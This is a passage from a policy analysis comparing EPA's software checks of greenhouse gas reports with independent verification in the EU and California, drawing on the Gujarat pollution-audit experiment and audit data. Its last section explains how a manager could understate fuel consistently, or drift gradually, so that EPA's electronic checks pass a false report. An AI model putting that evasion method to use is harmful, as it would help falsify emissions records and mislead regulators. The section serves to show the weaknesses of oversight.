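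The authority and the accreditation body must share what they learn. Each year the authority tells the accreditation body about relevant problems it found in verified reports, in inspections or in verifiers' files. If the authority's information shows that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat this as a complaint and respond within three months. It can suspend a verifier or reduce the range of industries the firm may work in. It must withdraw accreditation if the firm intentionally gave false information or if a court has found one of the firm's top managers or verification staff guilty of fraud.

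Even if an EU country hires no one to check every fuel figure, it still needs officials who can approve monitoring plans, decide on site visits and judge verifiers' work. This supports EPA's view in 2009 that supervising verifiers is a considerable task. EU countries can share some of this work. A country that finds it uneconomic to run its own accreditation body can use another country's, and a verifier accredited in one member state can generally work in the others.

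### California's version

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) accredits the verifiers itself. About 800 facilities and other entities report to CARB each year, and private or public verifiers examine most of the reports, according to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*. Verification is due by August 10, and individual verifiers must apply for reaccreditation every three years, according to CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting*.

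In California, a verifier can be a public agency as well as a private company. *GHG Verification Services*, from the regional Sac Metro Air District, describes the agency's team of two lead verifiers and one general verifier, all with CARB certification.

California allows both full and less intensive verification. In a full verification, the verifiers visit the site, assess the risks and draw up a sampling plan. In the years between full verifications, they may use that plan to check data and documents, usually without another visit, as long as they can still reach reasonable assurance. Until this year, a reporter needed a full verification at least once in each compliance period, the span of up to three years over which companies settle their accounts in the state's trading program.

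Amendments that changed California's rules on site visits and verifier rotation took effect on September 1, 2026, according to CARB's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. CARB describes the changes as streamlining and says the overall structure of reporting stays the same. The state's January proposal included remote visits for low-risk reporters and site visits once every three years, according to Trinity Consultants' *Proposed Amendments to the CARB Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting*. The amendments also extend reporting to areas including imported cement, hydrogen and underground carbon storage, so some verifiers will have to learn new industries.

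At the end of a verification, the verifier issues one of three statements. A positive statement means the report contains no material misstatement and follows the rules. A qualified positive statement means the report has no material misstatement but breaks another rule, for example because records are incomplete. An adverse statement means the verifier can't approve the report. CARB can then assign the reporter an emissions figure, which serves much the same purpose as the conservative estimate in the EU.

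California's threshold for a material misstatement in emissions is 5 percent for reporters of every size. For a refinery that reports 5 million tonnes, that is 250,000 tonnes, two and a half times the EU's limit. California's threshold is therefore more lenient toward the largest emitters, although its verifiers also ask reporters to correct smaller errors.

Before starting work, a verification firm must send CARB an assessment of its conflicts of interest. The regulation defines three levels of conflict. A firm that recently helped the reporter prepare its emissions inventory has a high conflict and may not verify the report. A firm with little or no other business with the reporter has a low conflict. A firm in between must propose a way to reduce the conflict. CARB says it publishes a list of reporters' conflict-of-interest status for its verifiers. California has about 800 reporters,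 so its screening work is about a tenth of what EPA wanted to avoid in 2009.

California has also limited how long a reporter can keep the same verifier. Before the 2026 amendments, a reporter had to change firms after six consecutive years and could not return to the old one for three years. This was stricter than the EU's rule, which requires the lead auditor to take a break but lets the firm stay.

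CARB also oversees the verifiers' performance, and its staff audit verifications using a checklist. If a report with a positive verification statement fails an audit, CARB can cancel the statement and require a different firm to verify the report again.

### What supporters expect from verifiers

The European Commission and California's air agency defend verification as part of their own programs. In 2009, many commenters on EPA's proposal argued for it in the United States. Washington, Oregon and New York have since adopted verification requirements.

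The main argument for independent verifiers is that they can examine evidence that never reaches the agency. The European Commission wants verifiers on site so that they can check the plant's boundaries, examine measuring devices and talk to staff. If an operator reports a plausible but wrong quantity, a verifier can check it against the invoice or the meter. An employee may also mention in an interview a meter failure that the operator might not have reported.

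EPA's own inspectors can do these things too, so the case for independent verifiers depends on how often someone visits each site. If EPA applied the EU's minimum of one visit every three years to its roughly 8,000 reporters, it would need about 2,700 visits a year, far more than the 100 that Grogan-McCulloch considered. A government could in principle pay for that many inspectors, but the EU gets the visits by requiring them for a report to be valid.

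Verification also covers reporters whose figures look normal. EPA follows up when something in a report stands out, whereas in the EU and California large reporters must produce evidence every year, even if no one suspects an error. Some small aircraft operators are exempt, and some verifications are less intensive than a full one. But if an operator has used a wrong factor for ten years without being flagged, the annual verification may be the only time anyone asks where the factor came from.

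The 2009 commenters also pointed to inaccurate reports that companies in existing programs had corrected because of verifiers. This is evidence that verifiers find errors that company managers missed or let pass. It doesn't show how many of those errors an agency's electronic checks would also have found, so it supports verification over a signature alone more strongly than over EPA's approach.

Independent verifiers also spare the regulator from hiring its own inspectors who understand refineries, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Under the EU's rules, the verification firms have to find and train these specialists, and each team must include someone with technical knowledge of the industry it is checking. The European Commission hopes that common rules will contribute to "a competitive market for verifiers". If more plants come under the program, firms can hire more staff without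 waiting for a government budget. But the knowledge then builds up in the firms. The accreditation body needs enough of it to recognize poor work, and an authority that never examines a plant itself may gradually lose the ability to do so.

A verifier can also see confidential data without the government collecting them. An EU verifier can examine sensitive production figures at the plant and compare them with invoices and laboratory records, which EPA's Inputs Verification Tool can't do. The regulation requires the verifier to keep the figures confidential. As with EPA's tool, though, the agency lacks the data it would need to compare one factory with another.

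Supporters consider verification especially important where companies trade allowances. CARB says accurate reports are necessary to calculate how many allowances each company owes. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes and reports 90,000. It surrenders 10,000 allowances too few and can sell the spare allowances to another company, which may then emit 10,000 tonnes more. Every company's account balances, but total emissions are 10,000 tonnes above the cap. Honest companies also have a reason to want their competitors' reports checked, because they pay for all the allowances they owe while a competitor that underreports does not.

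This is a good argument for careful checking, but the Acid Rain Program shows that a trading program can do without hired verifiers when it has hourly measurements from the chimney. The argument for sending someone to the plant is stronger when the main evidence is fuel bills and laboratory results kept there.

### When the reporter pays the examiner

The operator chooses and pays the verifier and can hire another firm the next year, so a verifier that finds many errors may worry about losing a client. The rules contain several safeguards against this problem, though they don't remove it.

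In the EU, a verifier may not own the company it checks, belong to it, or share managers or finances with it. It must also be independent of firms that trade emission allowances. It may not verify a report if it helped write the report or the monitoring plan, or provides technical help with the plant's monitoring system, because it would then be checking its own work. The European Commission extends this ban to consultants with close ties to the verifier, including those that pay or receive commissions for referring clients. In 2025, it added a similar ban for firms that advise a company on its climate-neutrality plan and then want to verify the company's progress.

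These rules keep a verifier from going easy on a client to protect a more valuable consulting contract. They help less if the verifier is afraid of losing the verification fee itself.

After auditing an industrial plant for five consecutive years, the lead auditor must stop auditing it for three. This brings in someone who hasn't grown used to the plant's explanations, but the new auditor may work for the same firm and have the same interest in keeping the client. The internal reviewer offers some protection against a lenient or careless auditor, but also works for the firm.

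The threat of losing accreditation is probably the strongest check on a verifier's incentive to please the client paying its fee. A firm that verifies 50 plants and approves a report it knows to be false risks the income from all 50 to please one client. That should deter a well-run firm if it thinks it has a real chance of being caught. But the accreditation body observes only a sample of each firm's work, and both the operator and the verifier know in advance when its assessors will attend.

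## The case for combining the two

A regulator can use private examiners without letting the reporting company choose them. It can also do without examiners if another organization already holds the data the regulator needs. Either way, the regulator controls the checking, as EPA does, but also gets evidence from the site or from outside the company.

The best evidence for regulator-assigned examiners comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose, paid and supervised pollution auditors.

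### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996, after inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the board. The board can fine or close a plant that breaks the limits.

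The scheme's rules included safeguards much like those in the EU and California. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants paid an average of 24,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

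The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
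- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. A back-check is a repeat measurement by an independent body, made to test whether the auditor reported truthfully. The staff came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen.
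- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare false reporting under the two systems.

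### What the back-checks revealed

Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within its legal limit. The pattern was clearest for dust in chimney gases. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the dust limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' dust readings were only slightly below the limit, where they would look believable.

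| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

An agency that compared all the reports could have noticed this bunching without visiting a plant. But the bunching alone would not have proved fraud, because plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply. The researchers needed the back-checks to rule that out.

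Auditors under the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Better incentives therefore seem to explain the improvement, rather than more honest firms joining the experiment.

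Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, since the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from accurate reports. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for readings less than 50 percent above the limit.

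The estimate of 0.21 also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine, including earlier violations at the same plants, but the size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also reports a test of whether the board could get similar results by inspecting plants more often itself. In preliminary results for a group of plants where inspections doubled from about two a year to four, inspectors cited more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. More visits may therefore not be enough. The results don't prove that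 the audit reform worked better, since the estimated effects of the two approaches on pollution are fairly close and both are imprecise.

### How far the result carries

The experiment introduced all four changes together and had too few plants to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no supervision can simply keep the money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional back-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor still won't measure properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

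Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the bonus itself helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else could have changed that year.

Back-checks are also practical because each one tests an auditor who works at many plants. A few repeat measurements can therefore discourage false reports at all of them. Suppose an auditing firm falsifies its reports for all 50 of its clients and the regulator rechecks a random 5 percent of plants. The firm has only about an 8 percent chance (0.95 to the 50th power) of escaping a recheck. If it falsifies only one report, its chance of escaping is 95 percent. Back-checks at this rate are therefore much more likely to expose habitual dishonesty than a single false report, though a large enough penalty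 could make even a 5 percent risk unattractive.

Greenhouse gas reports would be harder to back-check than chimney readings in Gujarat, where the colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later and expect roughly similar pollution. A second examiner can't measure the fuel a plant burned last March, so they would have to repeat the review of bills, meters and calibration records, and might see the same altered documents as the first. Back-checks would still expose a verifier who skipped the work or ignored an obvious error.

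Gujarat's ordinary audit system was also unusually weak. Audits sold for less than they cost to carry out, and the board gave the reports little serious review. EU verifiers face annual supervision and can lose their accreditation, so a reform there may have much less false reporting to remove. The experiment shows that conflicts of interest can ruin a verification system even when its written rules are sensible, but it doesn't show how often this happens in carbon markets.

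The reform also did not reach plants that stayed out of the system. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

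### What India adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network.

The board did not adopt the whole package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and had not begun on-site back-checks. A former official said that the board had taken up only the suggestions it considered feasible. 3ie thought that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. Without back-checks, the board lacks the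 measurement that revealed the false reports, and it can't tell whether the experiment's success has lasted.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which companies certify their own compliance. Neither had a system of private auditors to reform.

India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of auditors. The private audits supplement government inspections, and if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. An auditor who falsifies or conceals data can lose the right to work as an auditor. However, the rules also mention audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company that runs the site. If companies can use this route for mandatory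 audits, they will regain the power to choose their auditors, which the Gujarat reform removed. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in how the rules allocate authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

The choice of supervisor raises a similar concern. In March 2026, the government put the National Productivity Council in charge of certifying and monitoring auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. The council belongs to a government department that promotes industry, and the commerce minister is the council's president. Random assignment makes auditors more independent of the plants, but it doesn't protect them from a supervisor that might prefer that they report fewer violations.

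### Flight records in place of a verifier

The EU relies on data that small aircraft operators do not control. Its emissions trading directive (European Union, 2024) treats a small operator's emissions as already verified if Eurocontrol supplies the flight data and an approved tool calculates the result. The exemption covers operators that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and those that emit less than 3,000 tonnes on the flights currently in the trading system, which are mainly within Europe.

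Eurocontrol helps manage air traffic across Europe, so it has its own record of who flew where. The tool estimates each flight's fuel use from the aircraft type and distance, then converts it to CO2. If a business jet makes 100 flights in a year and the tool estimates two tonnes of fuel for each, the report would show about 630 tonnes of CO2, because burning a tonne of jet fuel releases a little over three tonnes.

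An operator may also enter its own flights into the tool, but the exemption applies only if the data come from Eurocontrol. The formula is the same in both cases, but an operator entering its own flights could leave some out. To hide flights from Eurocontrol, it would have to keep them out of the air traffic records. Eurocontrol also would not save any allowances by undercounting.

This makes the flight records stronger evidence than the Department of Energy figures that EPA uses. The plant has often supplied those figures itself, so a plant that carefully falsifies its emissions report can make the two match.

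The drawback is that the tool estimates fuel use instead of measuring it. An operator that saves fuel by flying more efficiently gets no credit, and one that burns more than expected pays nothing extra. The EU can tolerate this because these operators emit so little. PwC's *ETS Aviation small emitters* (2014), a study for the European Commission, counted 2,533 small non-commercial operators in 2012. They made up 88 percent of the operators in the system but produced 0.8 percent of aviation emissions. If the tool underestimated their emissions by 10 percent, total aviation emissions would be off by less than 0.1 percent.

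Verification was expensive for these operators relative to the emissions being checked. In PwC's survey, it cost an average of about €1,240 in 2011 for operators that typically emitted less than 1,000 tonnes. The sample was not representative, so the figure is only a rough guide. *ETS Aviation small emitters*, a summary by CE Delft, one of PwC's partners, reports that PwC listed an exemption from verification for operators using Eurocontrol's data among its most promising simplifications, and that the EU based its decision on the study.

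A similar arrangement could work for the gas-fired plant in the earlier examples. If the gas supplier sent its sales figures directly to the agency, the agency could detect both a unit error and deliberate underreporting of fuel. But the figures wouldn't include diesel that arrives by truck, and they would be little help in checking a cement kiln, where much of the CO2 comes from heating limestone. Aviation suits this method unusually well because the emissions come from burning fuel in flight, and one outside body records the flights.

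### Private examiners under contract to EPA

Where no such record exists, someone still has to visit the site. EPA could hire private firms to do the site audits it planned in 2009. Because EPA would choose the facilities and pay for the audits, the firms would have no reason to go easy on a facility to keep its business, unless they also worked for it in some other role.

EPA could send some auditors to plants that its electronic checks had flagged, for example to look for a kiln missing from a cement plant's report. It would also need to choose some plants at random, because a false report may never be flagged if its figures are consistent. With 100 random visits a year among 8,000 facilities, a given plant would have about a 12 percent chance of being visited at least once in ten years, which is a weak deterrent by itself. In a program that already requires verifiers, the same 100 visits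 might achieve more as back-checks, since each would test a verification firm that had approved many other reports.

An agency can choose the examiner, charge reporters a fee, and pay the examiner from the proceeds, much as Gujarat now makes plants pay a fixed price for an auditor they didn't choose. This avoids the most obvious objection, that taxpayers would have to pay for examinations that reporters pay for in the EU and California. The agency has to set the fee carefully. A flat rate may work for textile factories of similar size, but one that covers a small boiler plant would not pay for a proper examination of a refinery.

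Procurement is harder, because public tenders take time and an agency that hires the lowest bidder could end up with the same cheap, careless audits that Gujarat had. The agency can avoid competition on price by keeping a list of qualified firms, fixing the fee and assigning the work at random. In both years of the experiment, more auditors applied than the researchers needed, so enough firms were willing to work at a fair price. For a specialized industry, however, the list might contain only two or three firms, some of which also advise the companies they would examine. Frequent reassignment also loses what an examiner has learned about a complicated site. For such sites, Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year.

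An examiner's mistake also raises a question of liability. If a verifier hired by the plant overlooks a boiler, the plant can pursue the matter with the verification firm under their contract. If the agency sent the examiner, the plant may argue that the government accepted its figures. Self-certification largely resolves this problem, because the plant's representative has already signed for the report, and the rules can state that passing an audit does not excuse an error.

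If an examiner leaks a company's trade secrets or damages its equipment, self-certification does not help the company. India's 2025 rules treat unauthorized disclosure as professional misconduct, for which the government can permanently bar an auditor. That punishes the auditor but doesn't compensate the company, so an agency would also need to require insurance or accept the liability itself. Its examiners would need a legal right to enter the plant too, since the plant has not invited them. The Indian rules give government-assigned auditors the authority to enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents.

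## Which approach finds honest mistakes

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) examines how well EPA's software checks data from power-plant monitors. The test covered the Acid Rain Program and a related program, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which limits power-plant pollution that drifts from one eastern state to another. It did not cover greenhouse gas reports, which EPA checks with much the same kind of software.

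### Recalculating 234,250 instrument tests

The Inspector General's staff found 725 generating units with chimney monitors for both sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and drew 85 of them at random. Eight had shut down, which left 77. For these units, the staff collected the results of three instrument tests that plants had reported between January 2016 and March 2018:

- 231,132 daily calibration tests, in which the operator checks the monitor against gases of two known concentrations
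- 2,231 quarterly linearity tests, which use three concentrations to show whether the monitor is accurate across its whole range
- 887 accuracy audits, in which a test team measures the chimney gas by a separate method

For each test, the plant reports the readings and whether the monitor passed. The Inspector General's staff recalculated the results from the readings, and every one matched the pass or fail the plant had reported. About 1 percent of the reported results were failures or abandoned tests, so the plants were not marking everything as a pass.

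About 2.4 percent of the records had the wrong label. EPA sets a standard limit for each test and an alternate limit that a monitor may meet instead. In 5,725 records, the monitor had passed under the alternate limit but the plant reported a standard pass. Only four records had the opposite error. The emissions data were valid either way, because the monitor had passed. EPA's software did not check this label until March 2019.

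Eight of 231,132 calibration results, from three plants, did not match the recalculated values. The plants had changed a monitor's stated range after submitting the data, and the software didn't recheck the earlier results. Eight mismatches is negligible, but a range change that applied to a whole quarter could have affected many more results. EPA had the three plants resubmit their data and planned a check that would force such rechecks in future.

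The evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests, because all the tests come from 77 units and a plant that makes a mistake once may well repeat it every day. If 26 of the 725 units had reported an unsupported result, a random draw of 77 would have missed all 26 about 5 percent of the time. Errors of this kind were probably rare, but the sample can't rule out a couple of dozen units with problems.

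A perfect score is also not very surprising, because EPA's software makes the same calculation when a plant enters its data, and the plant has to fix critical errors before it can submit. The EPA Office of Inspector General repeated the calculation on data that EPA had already accepted, which confirmed that the software works as designed. This tested whether the submitted data were internally consistent, not whether the readings matched what came out of the chimney.

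A monitor can be wrong without anyone at the plant knowing. In 2009, EPA's Office of Inspector General warned that the agency lacked reasonable assurance that calibration gases were accurate. Suppose a cylinder labeled 100 parts per million actually contains 105. A technician adjusts the monitor until it reads 100 on this gas. From then on, the monitor understates emissions by about 5 percent and still passes its daily test. An accuracy audit might reveal the problem, but not if the test team's own gas had the same fault. EPA responded with a program in which laboratories routinely test the gases.

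The result probably applies only partly to greenhouse gas reports. It gives good reason to think EPA can write software that reliably finds contradictions. But most greenhouse gas reports don't include instrument tests, so they contain far fewer figures that could contradict one another.

### What 16 site audits found

Between January 2016 and June 2018, EPA or its contractor did site audits at 16 of the more than 1,000 plants in the two programs.

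These visits led to 50 recommendations, or about three per plant. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, nearly all dealt with conditions that EPA would not have discovered without going to the site. For example, plants must write a quality-control plan for their monitors but don't have to send it to EPA, so someone has to visit to check that it is complete.

Most of the recommendations told plants to update their plans, record events in the maintenance log, or use the right procedure for substitute data, the values a plant reports when a monitor isn't working properly. A wrong substitute value changes the reported emissions, while a missing log entry doesn't but may mean that nobody notices a monitor was faulty for a week. The 50 recommendations are good evidence that visitors find problems the software can't, but weak evidence that the software was leaving large errors in the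 data, because the Inspector General did not estimate how many tons of emissions the problems affected.

When EPA chose the 16 plants, it gave priority to coal-burning plants with high emissions and considered signs of trouble in their data, so other plants might have had fewer problems.

At about six audits a year, EPA would need more than 150 years to visit every plant once. The agency expected the states to do much of this work, but of the ten states the Inspector General contacted, nine did not carry out full audits and the tenth, Michigan, had not done one recently. New Hampshire did not do formal full audits, but its staff visited all six of the state's plants every year and, according to a state official, did at least as much as a full audit requires. States had once promised to audit 10 percent of their plants in return for federal grants, but that commitment disappeared sometime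 between 2004 and 2010. After the Inspector General raised the problem, EPA began drafting a shorter audit that state inspectors could fit into their other visits.

If site audits become this rare, agency checking is in practice limited to software and correspondence, and it loses most of its ability to find mistakes that don't appear in the data reported to the agency.

### EPA's questions about greenhouse gas reports

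Grogan-McCulloch reported that EPA questioned 35 percent of facilities in the greenhouse gas program for 2010 and 43 percent for 2011, but did not report how many corrections followed.

The missing number matters because some of the figures that EPA questioned may have been correct. If 80 percent of the 3,440 facilities that EPA contacted about their 2011 reports had made a real mistake, EPA's follow-up would have found errors at about a third of all facilities. If only 20 percent had, the share would be below 9 percent.

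Both years were also unusual because many companies were reporting for the first time. The program was still about the same size in 2023, with 7,544 facilities that emit greenhouse gases directly and 995 suppliers of fuels and industrial gases (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026, *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*). By then, most operators had probably learned to avoid the simplest mistakes, and EPA had had more than a decade to improve its checks, so the early figures are a poor guide to how many errors reporters make now.

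### What European authorities and verifiers count

The EU's figures look very different. Its trading system had 8,704 industrial installations in 2024. National authorities rejected 14 verified reports for breaking the monitoring rules and 23 for other reasons, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). Those 37 reports equal about 0.4 percent of the number of installations.

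France made 30 of the 37 rejections, although it analyzed only 30 percent of its reports in detail. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal analyzed every report in detail and listed no rejections. This is probably because countries differ in what they record as a rejection, not because French reports were so much worse. One authority might formally reject a report with a missing signature, while another asks the operator to sign it.

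The European Commission (2025) also counted 62 installations in 12 countries for which authorities made conservative estimates. This figure doesn't show how many reports failed verification, because authorities can make an estimate when a report is late as well as when the verifier gives a negative opinion, and more than half of the estimates were for years before 2024.

Older figures give a better idea of what verifiers find. The European Environment Agency's *Application of the EU Emissions Trading Directive* (2015) covers reports for 2013 from 29 countries, not including France and Italy. Verifiers listed 1,373 departures from the approved monitoring plan or permit ("non-conformities") that were not serious enough for a negative opinion, and made 1,843 recommendations for improvement. Authorities then rejected only 18 verified reports for breaking the monitoring rules. The agency took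 this as a sign of good compliance but added that authorities might be missing some faulty reports.

These totals exclude problems that operators corrected during verification, and national reporting was uneven. Ten of the 29 countries listed no issues, including Germany, which had the highest emissions and had not finished that year's verification when it replied.

Verifiers also missed things. The *Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues, 2015), commissioned by the European Commission, drew on interviews with authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers in 31 countries and on information about roughly five plants or aircraft operators in each. It judged that the system was working well overall but found some evidence of errors during verification. Some non-conformities came to light only when operators were planning improvements to their monitoring, and in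 the review's view someone should have found them earlier. Nine countries had no formal procedure for reviewing emissions reports, so an error the verifier missed there had a good chance of getting past the authority too.

By 2024, nearly all authorities checked whether reports were complete and consistent, and most did this for every report. The share of reports they analyzed in detail still varied widely, at 5 percent in Sweden, 10 percent in Belgium and 27 percent in Germany.

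The European Environment Agency also ran its own check on the 2013 data, dividing each country's reported emissions from each fuel by the amount burned. The result for a given fuel should be similar in every country. For hard coal, every country fell within the expected range. For natural gas, the reported fuel quantities looked too high in some countries, most clearly in the Czech Republic. National officials may have introduced the error when adding up the figures, so the verified reports could still be right. Either way, a verifier working at one plant at a time could not have made this comparison, which supports EPA's argument for a central dataset.

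### Why the counts cannot be compared

EPA questioned 43 percent of facilities in one year, and European authorities rejected 0.4 percent of verified reports in another. These figures alone cannot establish whether EPA's software finds more errors or European verifiers leave fewer behind, because they come from opposite ends of the process. EPA's figure counts the facilities it contacted before anyone knew whether their reports were wrong, while the European figure counts reports that an authority refused after the operator and the verifier had finished correcting them.

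The verifiers' non-conformities match EPA's questions more closely, but they don't measure the same thing either. The table shows how some typical situations would appear in each count.

| What happens | Adds to EPA's count of facilities contacted? | Adds to the EU's count of non-conformities? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator enters the wrong unit and fixes it before submitting | No | No |
| The wrong unit stays in the report until EPA or the verifier asks about it, and the operator then fixes it | Yes | No |
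| A figure is unusual but correct | Yes, if EPA asks the operator to explain it | No |
| The operator skipped a meter test that the monitoring plan required and can't make up for it | No, unless the reported figures look odd | Yes |
| The operator has used a slightly wrong factor for years and nobody notices | No | No |

The second row describes the mistakes that matter most in comparing the two approaches. EPA's count includes them along with an unknown number of false alarms, and the EU's count leaves them out. Neither count includes the last row. A program with poor checks could therefore report very few errors and look better than a program with good checks.

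The size of the mistakes is also missing. One boiler left out of a report may matter more than a hundred incomplete maintenance logs. A useful error rate would show how many tonnes the checking added to or subtracted from reported emissions.

A count of California's adverse statements, like a count of the EU's rejections, would miss the errors that operators corrected during verification.

### Plants that report to both EPA and California

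Large Californian plants that report to both the state and EPA offer a much better comparison, because the same staff prepare both reports and only one goes to a verifier. Oregon could provide more cases. It requires verification mainly for reports of 25,000 tonnes or more, according to the State of Oregon's *GHG Reporting Program Information for Responsible Entities*.

The simplest study would look at when plants correct their federal reports. EPA usually sends its first questions in early May, while California's verifiers have until August 10 to finish. If a verifier finds a mistake in a figure that appears in both reports, the operator also has to correct the federal report within 45 days. If many Californian plants resubmit their federal reports in August and September without EPA asking them to, and similar plants in states without verifiers don't, that would suggest verifiers are finding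 mistakes that EPA's checks missed.

A more thorough study would list every mistake that each side found in the same plants' reports. Suppose EPA's checks find 60, the verifiers find 80, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 120 different mistakes. The overlap also allows an estimate of how many both missed. The verifiers found 20 of EPA's 60, or one third. If they also found a third of the mistakes that EPA missed, their 80 are a third of the total, so there would be about 240 mistakes, and both sides would have missed about half of them.

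That estimate would probably be too low. Large mistakes are easier for both EPA and the verifiers to find, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. Researchers could reduce the problem by estimating the numbers of large and small mistakes separately.

They would also have to prevent one side from influencing the other. If EPA writes to a plant in May and the operator corrects both reports, the verifier never gets a chance to find the mistake. To avoid this, EPA could run its checks on a sample of California reports and hold back its questions until the verifiers had finished. The study should cover only figures that both programs define in the same way, since a difference in the rules could otherwise look like a mistake.

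Neither list would include a mistake that both the software and the verifier missed, such as a faulty meter with normal-looking readings. To find out which approach produces more accurate reports, an independent team would have to examine randomly chosen plants in California and similar plants in states without verifiers. If 10 percent of reports in one group and 20 percent in the other contained a sizable error, the team would need to examine about 200 plants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The California group would be about a quarter of the state's reporters, so the study would be large but feasible.

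Researchers could easily match federal and state reports, much as Barrett and colleagues used EPA's public files to link individual facilities to their locations and owners. Records of who found each mistake would be harder to get because they are in EPA's correspondence and the verifiers' internal files. Even if EPA ends most of its program, researchers could use data from past years for the simpler studies, but the experiment with delayed questions requires plants that still report to both EPA and the state.

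## Which approach catches deliberate false reports

The gas-fired plant burns 1,000,000 mmBtu of gas in a year and emits 53,060 tonnes of CO2. Suppose its manager deliberately understates the fuel quantity by 10 percent in every month and every field, then applies the formula correctly. The report shows 900,000 mmBtu and 47,754 tonnes. It omits 5,306 tonnes, but all its figures are consistent with one another.

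### Why the electronic checks pass the report

EPA's five types of check would probably give these results:

| Type of check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The fuel quantity with fixed limits | Normal |
| Statistical | Fuel use relative to capacity with that of similar plants | 68 percent instead of 76, and both are ordinary |
| Algorithm | The months with the annual total, the fuel with the emissions, and the fuel with the unit's rating | Everything agrees |
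| Outside data | The report with the figures the plant gave the Department of Energy | Agrees if the manager lowered those figures too |
| Year-to-year | This year's fuel with last year's | A 10 percent drop in the first year of the lie, and nothing after that |

The year-to-year check gives EPA its best chance of catching a deliberate false report, but only in the year when the reported figure first drops. If EPA asks about a 10 percent drop in fuel use, a manager can have an answer ready, since a mild winter or a slow year for the plant's customers could cause the same drop. A more patient manager can avoid the question by underreporting by another 2 percent each year, which comes to nearly 10 percent after five years. After either kind of drop, the check compares each false report with the previous false one, so the figures look normal.

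The software does make lying harder. EPA will probably contact a manager who lowers only the annual total or overlooks the figures sent to the Department of Energy. Electronic checks can therefore catch careless fraud and force a careful liar to falsify more documents, but they can't catch the careful liar without a figure from someone else.

### Records the manager did not write

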